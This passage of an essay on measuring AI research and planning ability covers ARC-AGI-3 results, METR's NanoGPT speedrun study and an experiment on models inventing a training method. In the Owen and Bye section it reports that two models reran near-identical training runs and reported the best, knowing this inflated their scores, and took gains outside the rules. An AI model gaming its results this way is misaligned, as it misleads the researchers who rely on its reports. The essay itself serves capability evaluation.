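with a maximum of 1. The human figure is that of the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs ten times as many actions as this player scores only 1 percent, so a score close to zero can conceal a good deal of partial success.

Scores rose from below 1 percent to 100 percent in about nine months, for several reasons. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model wrote a sixth as many tokens, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). With the same parameters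 and less compute, the model planned better because it still had access to its earlier reasoning.

Whether such settings are fair is disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided the tester states them along with the cost, but he does not accept software built for the benchmark.

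Outside software raised the same model's score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent this way, and a combination of two Claude models scored 99 percent. These scores are somewhat inflated, because any game with a score below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the higher score counted. The games were also public. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-built software had scored 97 percent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

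New training probably explains much of Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC Prize's unpublished games. The model scored 30.2 percent under the official setup, up from the previous record of 7.8 percent. ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and it did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

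The effect of more reasoning is easiest to see with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI let ARC Prize test at several levels of effort. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Official setup | With reasoning kept between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

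In the official setup, increasing the model's reasoning effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost almost in half, because the model needed fewer actions to finish a game. It would make no sense here to convert total inference compute into ability, since the better results used less compute. When its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize describes how Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

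The setup still matters a great deal in the newest results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent when its reasoning was kept and 70.3 percent when it was not. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the official setup, 81.2 percent. In a separate contest for openly published systems that run offline, the winner scored 72.56 percent. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that a small non-profit project from Vienna finished 1.4 points behind.

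The gap on these games had closed by December, though in March someone could reasonably have called it a difference in kind. Training newer models with more compute may have helped, but the largest documented gains for GPT-5.6 Sol came from memory and outside software.

### Where people overtake agents

A game from ARC-AGI-3 has a definite end, and the player soon finds out whether an idea works. Research usually has a less definite end and slower feedback, and METR (2026) has tried to measure how much an AI agent can achieve in it with a given budget. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human expert would improve something by the same amount. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the human does better on larger ones.

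METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them and had an AI model estimate the hours spent on each contribution. METR concluded that a further 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six models each up to $10,000 and up to five days to improve on a record from March 2026.

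The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in the timings. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster after trying some 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only 50 to 60 percent of these two models' gains.

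The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If 1 percent costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120. If it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, more than METR spent on any run. METR also left out the time contestants spent on background thinking, so its estimate of $2,500 is probably too low.

METR explains the pattern by comparing the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. The agents find the easy improvements quickly and cheaply, but a second run doesn't double the gains. One of the human contestants said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Most of the agents' money went on experiments, and METR doubts that a more economical setup would have led to much larger improvements.

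Runs of $10,000 are too short to show whether a larger budget would eventually close the gap. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with roughly equal gains from each doubling. Suppose an agent reaches 1 percent for $2,500 and gains a quarter of a percentage point with each doubling after that. It would reach 5 percent after 16 doublings, at a cost of about $164 million. At METR's rate, people would reach 5 percent for $12,500. If the agent's curve continued like that, the difference would be one of degree, but no company would pay to close it. If the agent ran out of easy improvements, the curve would flatten and the difference would be one of kind.

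Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran newer models on a related contest and cut them off from the internet so they couldn't copy published solutions. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how well they interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method.

### Inventing a training method

A harder test is to have a model invent a method that people have already found but it has never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to find a new way of training a model after pretraining. They used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, as the comparison.

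On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after correcting for gains outside the rules and for the slowdown Sol's method caused in training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the best results, though they wrote in their notes that this would inflate their scores.

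Reporting only the best run can make a score rise with compute even when the method doesn't improve, because more compute allows more runs. If a worthless method's results vary randomly around the baseline, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above it on average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

The models also fell short when they didn't have to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but it didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when it was given the paper. Some of the gap must therefore come from carrying out a long project rather than having the idea. Owen and Bye tested only one budget, so their result can't show whether the difference is one of degree or kind. Repeating the task with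 300 and 30,000 GPU-hours, and checking every claimed gain with fresh runs, would help show which it is.

A bigger budget also doesn't help an agent that leaves it unspent. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two other experiments, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer research questions from unpublished papers. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could see how much was left. Within the first day, they had dropped their most ambitious aims on the basis of poor or artificial data, and they never fundamentally changed course. When other AI models reviewed their work and pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

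### A new method or more training

These failures are mostly in high-level planning. The agents could write code and run experiments, but they chose poor intermediate goals and didn't replace them when they should have. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that planning at several levels needs a different design, built around a model of the world that predicts the results of actions in more or less detail. This view has some support, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If a system can't set good intermediate goals, extra compute lets it plan only a few more steps ahead. A method for setting them can let it find plans that would otherwise take more compute than anyone will ever have.

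The opposing view is that nobody has to design such a method by hand. Training rewards a model for finishing long tasks, and a model that sets sensible intermediate goals finishes more of them, so enough training should produce the habit. Astra's shorthand for planning moves looks like an example, as do the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, since a long proof depends on choosing the right intermediate results. Faisal writes that ARC Prize's organisers think these proofs and success on ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same abilities: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration.

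PlanBench results partly support both sides. Years of larger pretraining runs barely raised scores on the disguised problems. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning then raised them to 53 percent. The critics had said that progress would require a new method, and this was one. But it was a general training method with no built-in planner, and developers have since improved its results partly by using more compute.

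As in mathematics, models have succeeded at planning where feedback is quick and reliable. A program can check a plan for stacking blocks, and a player can see what each action in a game does, but in a research project there may be no clear sign for days that the main idea is wrong. Learning from a few attempts would help. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, and the first results suggested that current models struggle to learn from experience.

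If feedback is the obstacle, the question is whether skill at setting goals in mathematics and games carries over to projects where feedback is slow. Researchers could test this by training models with the same method but different amounts of compute, then giving them long projects in fields excluded from the training. If models trained with more compute kept completing longer projects, compute would be supplying the missing ability. If project length levelled off, the critics would be right about that method, though perhaps not about the next one. On the speedrun, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving almost immediately, while models released within a year of GPT-5 were still finding small gains after thousands of dollars of further spending.
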